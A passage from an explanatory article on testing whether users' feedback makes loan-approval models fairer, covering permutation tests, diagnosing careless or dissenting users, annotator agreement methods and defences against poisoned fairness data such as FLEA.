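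3. Repeat this for many shuffles, and treat the user's real feedback in exactly the same way.
4. Count how many shuffles did at least as well as the real feedback.

With $m$ shuffles, of which $b$ did at least as well, the p-value for a helpful effect is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

To test for harm, the developer counts the shuffles that did at least as badly. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1. Dividing $b$ by $m$ gives a p-value of zero to anyone who beats every shuffle, and no later correction can raise it. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero though none has any effect.

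Shuffling keeps the applications and the amount of feedback the same, so it tests only whether the user's choice of which decisions to call unfair made a difference. This would be a useful check on one of the more encouraging results in the first study, that almost everyone improved AOD for gender when the researchers used only unfair marks. Flipping labels at random might do the same, since it weakens the link between applicants' attributes and the model's decisions, which can shrink the gaps between groups. The fall in accuracy, which was largest in that version, fits this explanation. If random marks improved AOD as much as real ones, the gain could not be attributed to participants' judgment.

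The shuffles also remove the need to guess about blocks, because the developer can count how many random sets improve none of the nine outcomes. If 12 percent improve none, about seven of 58 users should fail by chance, no matter how the outcomes depend on each other.

Having little feedback from a user limits how low the p-value can go. If someone gave six judgments, two of them "unfair", the marks can be arranged in only 15 ways, including the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/15, or 0.067, however good or bad the feedback is. If an interface accepts only "unfair" marks, as in the second study, all the marks are the same and shuffling them changes nothing. The developer can instead pick as many applications as the user marked, at random, from those the user opened.

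A single comparison is not enough to show what differences chance produces. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained language model with itself on 200 math problems, using one answer per problem each time. The model seemed to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain it for six others. For another statistic, a stricter rule seemed to eliminate false gains when tested on one such comparison, but over 110 comparisons it still produced them at an average rate of 5.8 percent. A developer who tries one or two random feedback sets could be misled in the same way.

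### Testing many users

If nobody had a real effect, testing 58 users at the usual 5 percent level would produce about three false alarms. The chance of at least one would be 95 percent if the tests were independent. Testing all nine outcomes for each user would take 522 tests and produce about 26 false alarms.

The developer can avoid running nine tests per user by reducing the nine outcomes to one number, such as the user's largest improvement after dividing each outcome by its standard deviation across the random sets. Comparing this number with the same number for each random set gives one p-value per user and accounts for correlations between the outcomes.

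The simplest way to correct for testing many users is *Bonferroni's* correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 58 users, each p-value has to be below 0.00086. Reaching that takes at least 1,159 shuffles per user, and each user needs at least 13 judgments for there to be enough different arrangements. With five seeds and 10 seconds per training, testing everyone would take about 39 days on one machine.

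A faster approach is to run 19 shuffles for every user, which takes about 16 hours, and continue only with those who still look unusual. Dropping the others early cannot create false flags, as long as the remaining users complete the full number of shuffles. The developer can also control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false flags among all flags, as Xu and colleagues did. If six users stood out, the standard method would require p-values of about 0.005, which 193 shuffles can reach. Controlling this rate is good enough for deciding whose feedback to examine more closely, but Bonferroni's stricter rule makes more sense if a flag leads straight to exclusion.

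Flagged users then need a second test on new data, because people with the most extreme results have usually had some bad luck as well, and their measured effects tend to overstate the harm. In the first study, the developer could have used half of the 30,000 test applications to flag users and the other half to confirm the results. Even then, only new feedback from the same user can show whether their original judgments were typical.

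A confirmed effect can still be too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates gaps that are statistically detectable from gaps that are unacceptable in practice, and tests whether a gap exceeds an allowance set in advance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) tests for gaps above 0.05 in one of its examples. For user feedback, the minimum change the developer chose earlier can serve as the allowance. Without this allowance, almost any user would fail on a very large test set for lowering DPR by a trivial amount.

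### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no improvement does not show that there was none. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) blurs this distinction by issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever its test fails to detect a gap, which makes a certificate easier to get with a smaller test set. A developer would make the same mistake by labeling users as non-improving whenever their feedback produced no statistically significant improvement.

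In the example with 500 women, suppose that a user's feedback truly raises DPR by 0.03, a net gain of nine women with loans, and that about 20 decisions change. The sign test would detect this effect only about half the time. Noise from training and from the small number of judgments would make detection even less likely.

A developer can show that a user does not help only if the confidence interval excludes any worthwhile gain. In the example where 12 women lost loans and 8 gained them, DPR fell by 0.013, and the 90 percent interval runs from −0.038 to +0.011. If the minimum meaningful change is 0.03, this interval excludes a meaningful improvement in DPR but not a meaningful harm. It covers only the error from the test set, so an interval that included all sources of error would be wider.

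Under the strict rule, a user counts as non-improving only if the interval stays below the minimum for every measure and attribute on the list. Some users will clearly improve something, some will clearly improve nothing, and for the rest the data will be inconclusive. Most people who gave six judgments will be in the inconclusive group. The developer can ask them for more feedback, or use a weighting method that shrinks uncertain estimates toward the average user, but has no grounds for calling them non-improving.

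## Finding out why a user's feedback does not help

A user's feedback may fail to improve a model's fairness for several reasons. The user may have clicked carelessly, misunderstood the task, or applied a different idea of fairness from the one behind the developer's measures. They may also have made a reasonable change that had side effects because the attribute they changed is correlated with a protected one. These causes can all have the same effect on DPR or AOD, but they call for different responses. A careless user might do better with more time, whereas someone with a different idea of fairness has done what the developer asked.

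| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Gives different answers about the same application, or answers very fast | Repeat some applications later in the session |
| Misunderstanding | Answers steadily, but the effect is the opposite of what the user wants | Ask what the user expects a mark or a weight to do |
| Different idea of fairness | Answers steadily and improves something that is not on the developer's list | Ask for the user's own criterion and calculate it |
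| Side effects | Harms a group through attributes that seem unrelated to it | Apply the user's changes one at a time |

Several causes can apply to one person. The loan studies did not separate them, but their data contain some evidence on each.

### A different idea of fairness

In the first study by Taka and colleagues, many participants seem to have been judging whether the applicant could afford the loan. On average, those who changed the weight of income raised it by 313 percent, and those who changed the weight of years in the current job raised it by 105 percent. The 39 who changed the weight of car ownership cut it by an average of 63 percent, and the 28 who changed the weight of gender cut it by 73 percent. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, 26 percent of participants said they had looked at affordability, while 16 percent mentioned equality of opportunity and 15 percent mentioned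 treating similar individuals alike.

A user who judges applicants by affordability may object when the model accepts someone with a low income. If women in the data earn less than men, retraining on these objections will tend to lower women's acceptance rate and the DPR for gender. The feedback has the effect the user intended, but it looks harmful by the developer's measure.

The number of people who change a weight is only a rough guide to what they care about. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, where the interface showed some fairness figures by default, 44 of the 66 participants changed the weight for age, 28 for car ownership and 26 for gender. Car ownership's lead over gender had almost disappeared, possibly because the display drew attention to the protected attributes. The questionnaire mentioned earlier is better evidence, because 31 of the 66 defined fairness as equal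 treatment regardless of protected status, which DPR and AOD do not measure.

Luo and colleagues studied such ideas directly with the 26 laypeople described earlier. Participants thought aloud as they used a prototype to rank the attributes they wanted to check, match each with a fairness measure and set the largest gap they would accept. Only two of the dataset's 20 attributes, age and gender, have legal protection.

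Participants matched measures to particular attributes, and some preferred to design their own. Experts usually apply the same measure or measures to every attribute, and Luo and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness use only one. A user's feedback could therefore fail every test on a developer's list and still improve what the user wanted to improve. However, the sessions do not show what participants in the loan experiments had in mind when they marked a decision as unfair.

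To check this, the developer can ask users at the start which attributes they want to protect and what they would count as fair, then calculate that criterion for each user's personalized model. If a user wants people with and without cars to have similar acceptance rates, the developer should calculate the DPR for car ownership. The developer needs to record users' answers before looking at any results, because with 49 attributes and five group measures, almost any feedback will improve at least one measure for some attribute by chance.

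### Side effects through other attributes

The best evidence of side effects comes from the weights that people suggested in the study by Nakao and colleagues. The helpful and harmful halves did not differ significantly in the weight they suggested for nationality (p = 0.27), but they did for credit risk and loan type (both p < 0.001). The average weight for credit risk was −0.81 in the helpful half and −1.0 in the harmful half. For loan type, it was −0.07 in the helpful half and +0.04 in the harmful half.

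Nakao and colleagues also list joint mortgages (p = 0.04) and years of business with the bank (p = 0.07) as attributes with large differences. With 26 attributes in the model, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, so these two results are weak. For credit risk, the standard deviation in the harmful half was below 0.001, so nearly all 115 people had the same value. This looks more like a default setting or the end of a slider than 115 separate opinions.

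Logistic regression makes the mechanism easy to see, because an applicant's score is a weighted sum of their attributes. If a user changes the weight of attribute $k$ by $\Delta w_k$, the gap between the average scores of citizens and foreigners changes by

$$\Delta \text{gap} = \Delta w_k \left(\bar{x}_{k,\text{citizens}} - \bar{x}_{k,\text{foreigners}}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is a group's average value on that attribute. Suppose that 30 percent of citizens and 60 percent of foreigners have a high-risk rating, which the data record as 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise. A user who thinks that the model relies too much on these ratings moves the weight from −1.0 to −0.8. The average score rises by 0.06 for citizens and by 0.12 for foreigners, so the gap narrows by 0.06 although the user never touched nationality. A user who made the weight more negative would widen the gap just as unintentionally.

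Marks on single decisions can have the same effect. A user who objects whenever the model rejects an applicant who has held the same job for years will make the model more likely to accept such applicants. Few applicants under 25 have held a job that long, so the feedback may make the model less fair to young applicants even if the user never thought about age.

The software can also add side effects to a user's feedback. Taka and colleagues rescaled the attribute weights after each change so that they again summed to 1, which meant that changing one weight changed all the others. For example, if gender has a weight of 0.10 and a user adds 0.25 to the weight of income, rescaling divides every weight by 1.25 and gender drops to 0.08.

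To find the source of a side effect, the developer can restore one changed attribute at a time to its original weight and recalculate the measures. If the harm disappears when credit risk goes back to its old weight, the user's change to that weight caused it. If the feedback consists of marks on applications, the developer can group the marked applications by job record, income and so on, then retrain without one group of marks at a time. Several changes may cause harm only in combination, in which case no single restoration will remove all of it.

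### Misunderstanding the task or the model

Some participants found the task hard. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, 21 responses described the interface as complex and at times confusing, though 11 called it easy, simple and clear. In the first study, only about a quarter of participants clicked on the diagram that showed how attributes influenced decisions.

Some of the suggested weights could reflect either a different idea of fairness or a misunderstanding of what a weight does, and the data would be the same in both cases. In the first study, participants who changed the weight of age raised it by an average of 63 percent, and those who changed the weight of marital status raised it by an average of 134 percent. They may have believed that lenders should take more account of both attributes, or they may have thought that a higher weight would give an attribute more protection,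 when it actually tells the program to use that attribute more. In the second study, the average percentage change for gender was infinite, which means that at least one participant raised its weight from zero.

Marks can also be misread. Suppose a user notices that the model accepts a citizen but rejects a foreigner with a similar application. They mark the citizen's acceptance as unfair because they think the foreigner should get a loan too. Retraining on this mark instead makes the model stricter with people like the citizen. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, more than half of the "unfair" marks were on accepted citizens, so it would help to know how many participants wanted those applicants to lose their loans.

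A developer can reveal such mistakes by asking questions about the system that have correct answers regardless of what the user thinks is fair. For example, the developer can ask whether marking a rejection as unfair will make the model more or less likely to accept similar applicants, or which of two groups on the screen has the lower acceptance rate. Asking whether a particular rejection was fair, and scoring the reply against the developer's opinion, would fail to distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement.

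If a user answers wrongly, it is worth explaining the point and letting them review their earlier feedback. If they then change their marks as one would expect from the explanation, misunderstanding was probably why their feedback did not help.

### Repeating applications to detect carelessness

Nakao and colleagues left out attention checks to avoid interrupting people, and relied instead on the exclusions described earlier. Among the remaining participants, those who marked a larger share of decisions as unfair tended to rate the system as less fair, but the correlation was weak (−0.22). Carelessness would weaken this correlation, but so would a belief that a few bad decisions do not make a whole system unfair.

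A better check is to show the same application twice and compare the answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend this for people who compare chatbot responses, where there is also no true answer. They assume that an annotator treats a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and answers the rest by tossing a coin. Even careful people sometimes change their minds, which they do with probability $\delta/2$. The chance that the two answers to a repeated item match is then

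$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

A user who is careful on 80 percent of items, with $\delta$ at 0.1, should match 86 percent of the time, while one who never pays attention should match half the time.

A coin toss is a poor model of careless answers about loans, because people don't mark decisions as fair and unfair equally often. Participants in the study by Nakao and colleagues marked about 80 percent of the decisions they reviewed as fair. A person who clicked at random in those proportions would match on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of repeated applications, and the formula would wrongly count them as careful on more than a third of those applications. A person who marked everything as fair would match every time. The developer should therefore compare each user's match rate with the rate expected from that user's own proportion of marks, and look separately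 at anyone who nearly always gives the same answer.

Repeats also take up time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, advise leaving at least 20 other items between the two showings so that people do not answer from memory. They recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person for a reliable estimate. Participants in Nakao and colleagues' study marked about 35 applications on average, so 5 to 8 percent would give only two or three repeats, while 15 to 20 repeats would add roughly half as much work again. At best, short sessions can identify extreme cases. The interface also has to allow repeats, but the one in the second study by Taka and colleagues locked each application once the user had judged it.

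Comparing users with an expert takes even more items. Liu and colleagues calculated how many checked answers it takes to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, for example, 80 percent of items. On three of four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 answers per person, because many choices were so close that careful people would disagree. The fourth dataset consisted mostly of clear choices and would need far fewer. Few people would judge that many loan applications. The expert may also have a different idea of fairness from the user.

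### What inconsistent answers mean

Users can give inconsistent answers without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on decades of survey research, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for this in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and found 44 cases in which someone rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In one case, a person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

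The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to errors such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. These classifications depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange, so they are only suggestive. They do show why a developer should offer an "unsure" button, which lets someone with no view on an application say so without adding a random label to the training data.

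The wording of a case can also affect a user's feedback. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot, Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. A developer could test for this by describing an application in two equivalent ways, for instance with the applicant's monthly income in one version and yearly income in the other.

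Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6 percent of the requests. They split the annotators at the median, so the "highly inconsistent" ones were half of the group. They then repeatedly drew five annotators at random for each request and took the majority view. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6 percent may combine the two counts, in which case removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for less than 18.6 percent of the requests.

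Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. They divided the variation in a person's ratings within a topic, such as one category of harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. But requests on one topic can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will look less consistent than someone who condemns every request on the topic.

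This could help explain another of their findings, that the more consistent half rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so removing the rest made the overall judgment stricter. A developer who removes inconsistent users from a loan study could likewise unintentionally shift the average opinion and change whose views the model reflects. Repeated applications are a safer test because they compare a person's answers to the same question.

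Demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance. Inconsistency also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Developers can also compare users with each other. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in the 1970s, estimates how often each person is wrong without needing any of the correct answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A common version has four steps.

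1. Take the majority's answer to each question as the provisional truth.
2. Compare each person's answers with it to estimate their error rates.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, giving more influence to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Let $q_n(k)$ be the probability that $k$ is the true answer to question $n$, and let $d(k)$ be the overall share of questions with that answer. $A_m(j,k)$ is the chance that person $m$ answers $j$ when the truth is $k$, and $y_n^{(m)}$ is the answer that person $m$ gave. Step 2 and step 3 are then

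$$A_m(j,k) = \frac{\sum_n q_n(k)\,\mathbf{1}[y_n^{(m)}=j]}{\sum_n q_n(k)}, \qquad q_n(k) \propto d(k)\prod_m A_m\!\left(y_n^{(m)},k\right)$$

The sums cover the questions that person $m$ answered, and the product covers the people who answered question $n$. Step 2 also updates $d(k)$ to the average of $q_n(k)$ over all questions.

For example, suppose three users, A, B and C, check whether 100 loan decisions followed the lender's written rules, a question with a correct answer. All three agree on 45 decisions. A disagrees with the other two on 13, B on 21 and C on 21. For simplicity, assume that half of the decisions followed the rules and that each user is equally accurate on decisions that followed them and decisions that did not.

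A sides with the majority on 87 decisions, and B and C on 79 each, so their starting accuracies are 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79. When A disagrees with both of the others, the odds that A is right are

$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{(0.79/0.21)^2} = 0.47$$

which is a probability of 0.32. The method uses such probabilities to update the accuracies, then updates the probabilities again.

| | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Chance that A is right when alone |
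|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| After one round | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Final result | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

B and C disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with A, which suggests that A is more accurate. By the end, A's answers outweigh theirs on the 13 disputed decisions.

This often works well when there is a correct answer to find. Ibrahim and colleagues report results on three datasets labeled by online workers. On one, the method had an error rate of 12.0 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for majority voting. On the other two, it reduced the error rate from 10.3 to 7.3 percent and from 34.9 to 30.0 percent.

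### When the majority is a poor guide

The method assumes that each question has one true answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for subjective judgments. The fairness of a loan decision is often subjective. Suppose four users judge decisions by whether the applicant can afford the loan, and a fifth judges them by whether the model treats similar men and women alike. The two standards lead to different answers on 40 of 100 applications. Because the four always agree, the method estimates their error rate at zero and the fifth user's at 40 percent, even though the fifth user may be the only one whose feedback improves DPR for gender.

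Even when there is a true answer, the data alone cannot show that the majority has found it. In the example with A, B and C, accuracies of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30 would fit their answers exactly as well as 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70 if every "true" answer were reversed. The method returns the higher accuracies only because it starts from the majority's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that settling this requires prior knowledge, such as an assumption that people are mostly right.

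Shared biases violate a further assumption, that people make their mistakes independently. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) found such biases among people who checked Wikipedia comments for toxic language, with about ten people checking each comment. Of the comments rated by both groups, native English speakers called 16.9 percent toxic and non-native speakers 11.8 percent. The figures were 16.4 percent for women and 12.1 percent for men. If most users come from one group, a person's agreement with the majority partly reflects whether they belong to that group.

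Liu and colleagues had no true labels, so they used the majority's labels to estimate each annotator's errors. They found significant differences by age on all three datasets, but a different mix of annotators could have changed the majority's labels and therefore which annotators appeared to make more errors. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that group people who make similar mistakes and then combine the groups' answers. This stops like-minded people from counting as independent confirmation of each other, but it cannot show which group is right.

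When users judge fairness, a high error rate estimated by the Dawid-Skene method shows only that a user disagrees with the others. Developers should therefore use the method only for factual questions, such as whether an application contains an error.

### Showing users the effect and asking again

Some causes become clear only when users see what their feedback did. Showing them the effect is not enough, since participants in the second study by Taka and colleagues could see the measures and still made some of them worse. To diagnose the cause, a developer also needs to ask users after each change whether the result was what they wanted, which the researchers did not do.

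A user who says "I didn't want that" about the result of their feedback has probably misunderstood the task or caused a side effect. If they approve of the result and can explain it, they probably have a different idea of fairness. But someone deliberately trying to make the model less fair could also approve.

Plain charts are probably the best way to show the effect. When Taka and colleagues asked what people had used to check fairness, 39 responses mentioned the charts of accepted and rejected applicants in each group, more than mentioned either DPR or AOD. The developer should avoid labeling the change as good or bad, because users may otherwise give the answer they think the developer wants.

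The checks work best in this order, with the cheapest ones first and the user's stated aim on record before any results.

1. At the start of the session, ask which attributes the user wants to protect and what they would count as fair.
2. Look for implausibly fast answers, identical marks throughout and unfinished work.
3. Compare the user's answers to repeated applications with the match rate expected by chance. If the answers are unreliable, ask for new feedback with more time and an "unsure" option before looking for other causes.
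4. Ask factual questions about what marks and weights do. Explain any mistakes and let the user revise their feedback.
5. Calculate the criterion that the user named at the start. If it improved, record a different idea of fairness, even if the developer's own measures got worse.
6. Undo the user's changes one at a time to find any that harm a group through a correlated attribute.
7. Show the user which decisions changed and how each group's acceptance rate moved, and ask whether they intended this.
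8. Invite the user to revise their feedback and to judge some new applications, then retrain and measure the effect again. If the harm remains and the user stands by their feedback, treat it as a disagreement about fairness unless there is separate evidence of an attack. If the answers still do not fit any of the causes, record the cause as unknown.

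## Detecting users who try to make a model less fair

Some people may give harmful feedback on purpose. *Data poisoning* means supplying training data meant to make the resulting model worse. A lender that retrains its model on feedback from strangers is vulnerable to it. An attacker might want the lender to accept more people like themselves or to reject a group they dislike. A competitor might want to get the lender into trouble with a regulator.

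Harm alone is not enough to identify an attacker, since careless, mistaken and dissenting users can cause the same harm. Checking accuracy may not help either. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) point out in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that a model's bias might go unnoticed for a long time if the model stays accurate, especially where nobody collects protected attributes when the model makes decisions.

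The loan studies would not have been hard to attack. Taka and colleagues recruited people online, paid them £5 each and, in the first study, let them choose which and how many of the 1,000 applications to judge. The live fairness measures in the second study would help an attacker as much as an honest user.

But participants could only mark decisions on real applications and propose attribute weights. They could not invent applicants or alter anyone's recorded gender or income. Most research on poisoning assumes a much more powerful attacker, so its results are closer to an upper limit on the harm that users' marks could do.

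### How much harm bad data does

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, compared several attacks on three datasets and four types of model, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured unfairness as the gap between men and women in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. The table shows some of their results after adding as many bad rows as there were clean ones. For the older attack, it uses a version tuned to preserve accuracy. Figures are changes in percentage points, and a positive change in the gap means the model became less fair.

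| | Older attack, accuracy | Older attack, gap | New attack, accuracy | New attack, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −0.3 | +33.6 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −1.3 | −5.0 | −30.6 | +77.5 |
| German credit, logistic regression | +2.5 | −1.8 | −23.5 | +82.8 |
| German credit, decision tree | −1.5 | −5.8 | −21.5 | +76.5 |

At this dose, Chan and Tong's new attack lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 points across all twelve combinations of dataset and model, although they describe it as maintaining overall performance. A routine accuracy check would catch most of these drops. The older attack is more worrying for logistic regression on COMPAS, where it widened the gap by 34 points and hardly changed accuracy. Yet the same attack made the decision trees slightly fairer, so a lender cannot tell how exposed its own model is from tests on another type of model.

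In these tests, half of the training rows were bad. If a developer gives all the feedback together as much weight as the original data, an attacker would have to supply all the feedback to control half the total weight. Six of 58 equally active users would control about 5 percent of it.

### Why merged data cannot be fully protected

Konstantinov and Lampert considered an attacker who controls a random share of the training rows, can replace them with anything, and knows the rest of the data and the training method. They proved that no training method can then guarantee a model close to the best available in both accuracy and fairness, however much data it has. In the worst case, even a 5 percent share can be enough to rule out this guarantee.

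The proof relies on two situations that produce the same data. Suppose a lender has 950 honest rows and an attacker adds 50 more.

| Type of applicant | Honest rows | Attacker's rows |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 830 men who repay | none |
| Temporary staff | 70 women who default | none |
| Self-employed | 25 women who repay | 25 men who default |
| Part-time | 25 men who default | 25 women who repay |

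The lender has to choose between two models. Both accept permanent staff and reject temporary staff. The first also accepts the self-employed, and the second accepts part-timers instead. On the honest rows, the first model makes no errors and accepts 26 percent of women and 97 percent of men. The second makes 50 errors and accepts every man and no women, so the gap between men and women is 100 percentage points instead of 71.

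The lender cannot tell which model is right, because the merged data would look exactly the same if the attacker's 50 rows were honest and the other 50 were false. In that case, the second model would be the better choice. Any training method must therefore choose the wrong model at least half the time in one of the two cases. More data would not help, because the number of false rows would grow in proportion.

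In a variant of the proof, the attacker leaves accuracy at its best possible value and still widens the gap in acceptance rates by at least

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\,1\right)$$

where $P_0$ is the smaller group's share of the population. With 5 percent bad data and a group that makes up 10 percent of applicants, that is 25 points.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a more optimistic answer. They let the lender use a model that sometimes ignores the application and decides at random. Some such model satisfies demographic parity on the corrupted data and loses accuracy only in proportion to $\alpha$. For equal opportunity, the accuracy loss can grow with the square root of $\alpha$, so cutting the bad data to a quarter only halves the limit on that loss. For equalized odds, a small share of bad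 data can still force a large loss of accuracy.

Their guarantee limits the loss of accuracy, though, and the model only has to look fair on the corrupted data. Blum and colleagues also calculate how misleading that can be. For a group that makes up a share $r$ of the population, bad data can shift a fixed model's measured acceptance rate by up to

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r+\alpha}$$

The table applies both formulas, in percentage points.

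| Bad data | Group's share | Extra gap an attacker can force in the worst case | Largest shift in the measured acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 5% | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 25 | 34 |

Small groups are the most vulnerable to these users, so a developer should judge the risk by the smallest group it wants to protect. Random models are more useful as theory than as a remedy, because it would be hard to justify a loan refusal made by chance to the person refused.

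The impossibility result covers the worst case among possible sets of models and assumes the lender has a single dataset of unknown quality, so not every lender will necessarily face these losses. A developer who collects feedback usually also has records of past loans that users could not have altered. Measuring fairness on some of those records, and not on the feedback, removes the distortion in the last column. Konstantinov and Lampert note that even a small trusted dataset can help greatly.

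The developer also knows who gave each judgment, if it keeps the records. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) concludes that no method can guarantee accurate and fair learning from data whose sources have already been merged. The developer should therefore store each judgment with the account, the time, the application and any proposed weights, instead of keeping only the relabeled rows.

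### How FLEA filters out bad sources

FLEA, short for "Fair Learning against Adversaries", compares data sources before training and drops those that look harmful. A source might be a hospital or a data vendor. For each pair of sources, FLEA calculates three numbers:

$$\text{disc} = \max_h \left|\text{err}_1(h)-\text{err}_2(h)\right|$$

$$\text{disp} = \max_h \left|\text{gap}_1(h)-\text{gap}_2(h)\right|$$

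$$\text{disb} = \left|\text{share}_1-\text{share}_2\right|$$

The *discrepancy* (disc) is the largest difference in error rate that any model $h$ of the chosen type can have between the two sources. If one such model has an error rate of 10 percent on one source and 35 percent on the other, the discrepancy is at least 0.25.

The *disparity* (disp) does the same for the gap in acceptance rates between groups. If a model's acceptance rate for men is 20 percentage points higher than for women in one source and 10 points lower in the other, the disparity is at least 0.30. The *disbalance* (disb) compares the share of each source that comes from one of the groups, which catches an attacker who leaves out women's applications.

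Trying every possible model would take too long, so for each pair FLEA trains one classifier to approximate the discrepancy and another to approximate the disparity. It then works in four steps.

1. Add the three numbers to get a distance between each pair of sources.
2. For each source, sort its distances to all sources, including a distance of 0 to itself, and take the value at a chosen quantile. The default is just over one half, which for five sources means the third smallest.
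3. Sort these values, find the one at the same quantile, and keep every source that does not exceed it.
4. Merge the remaining sources and train the model.

Here is an invented example in which sources 4 and 5 contain false data.

| Source | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | Third smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
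| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The third smallest value in the last column is 0.3, so FLEA keeps sources 1, 2 and 3. It drops sources 4 and 5, even though they closely resemble each other, because it keeps only sources that are close to a majority of the sources. If three of the five sources contained the same false data, the rule would keep those three and drop the two honest ones.

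Iofinova and colleagues prove that FLEA works if more than half of the sources are clean and each source is large enough. Any model's accuracy and demographic parity, measured on the data FLEA keeps, are then close to their true values. For $n$ rows per source, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee holds even if one attacker coordinates all the bad sources. FLEA keeps a bad source only if its changes are too small to matter. When half or more of the sources are bad, no method can solve the problem in general.

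They tested FLEA on four standard datasets, each split into five sources, two of which could be bad, and on census data from 51 US sources, one per state. Each test covered eleven conditions, ten with manipulated data and one with unchanged data. The table shows the worst result across these conditions for a logistic regression trained to be fair by gender. "Clean only" is a model trained with perfect knowledge of which sources were clean. The gap is the difference in acceptance rates in percentage points, and accuracy is in percent.

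| | Gap, no filter | Gap, FLEA | Gap, clean only | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, FLEA | Accuracy, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| COMPAS | 21.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 63.1 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| Drug use | 27.7 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| German credit | 21.3 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 58.0 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| States, 5 bad | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
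| States, 20 bad | 26.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| States, 25 bad | 26.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 75.1 |

These results are strong and weaken only when nearly half the sources are bad. Training one model per source and taking a majority vote was much less reliable. On the German credit dataset, it left a gap of 38 points, which is larger than the gap with no protection.

FLEA helped less with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model Taka and colleagues used. On German credit, it narrowed the worst gap from 23.8 to 15.6 points, while training on clean sources alone would have narrowed it to 7.2. Iofinova and colleagues still used linear classifiers to filter the sources in this test, a shortcut their proof does not cover.

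### Why FLEA does not carry over to individual users

Individual users give far too little data to be treated as separate sources. The smallest sources in these experiments had about 160 rows, and one participant in the first loan study gave six judgments. Iofinova and colleagues warn that disparity is hard to estimate from small samples and that a noisy estimate can lead FLEA to drop clean sources.

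With six judgments per person, the distances would be almost meaningless, because a linear model with 49 attributes can usually fit any labels on up to 50 different applications. If two people each judged six applications, with no overlap, some model matches all of the first person's labels and none of the second's, so the discrepancy is 1. Another model accepts only the men among the first person's applicants and only the women among the second's, so the disparity is 2.

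Both values are at their maximum regardless of what the two people answered. Only the disbalance would differ between pairs, so FLEA would flag people based on which applicants they chose to look at.

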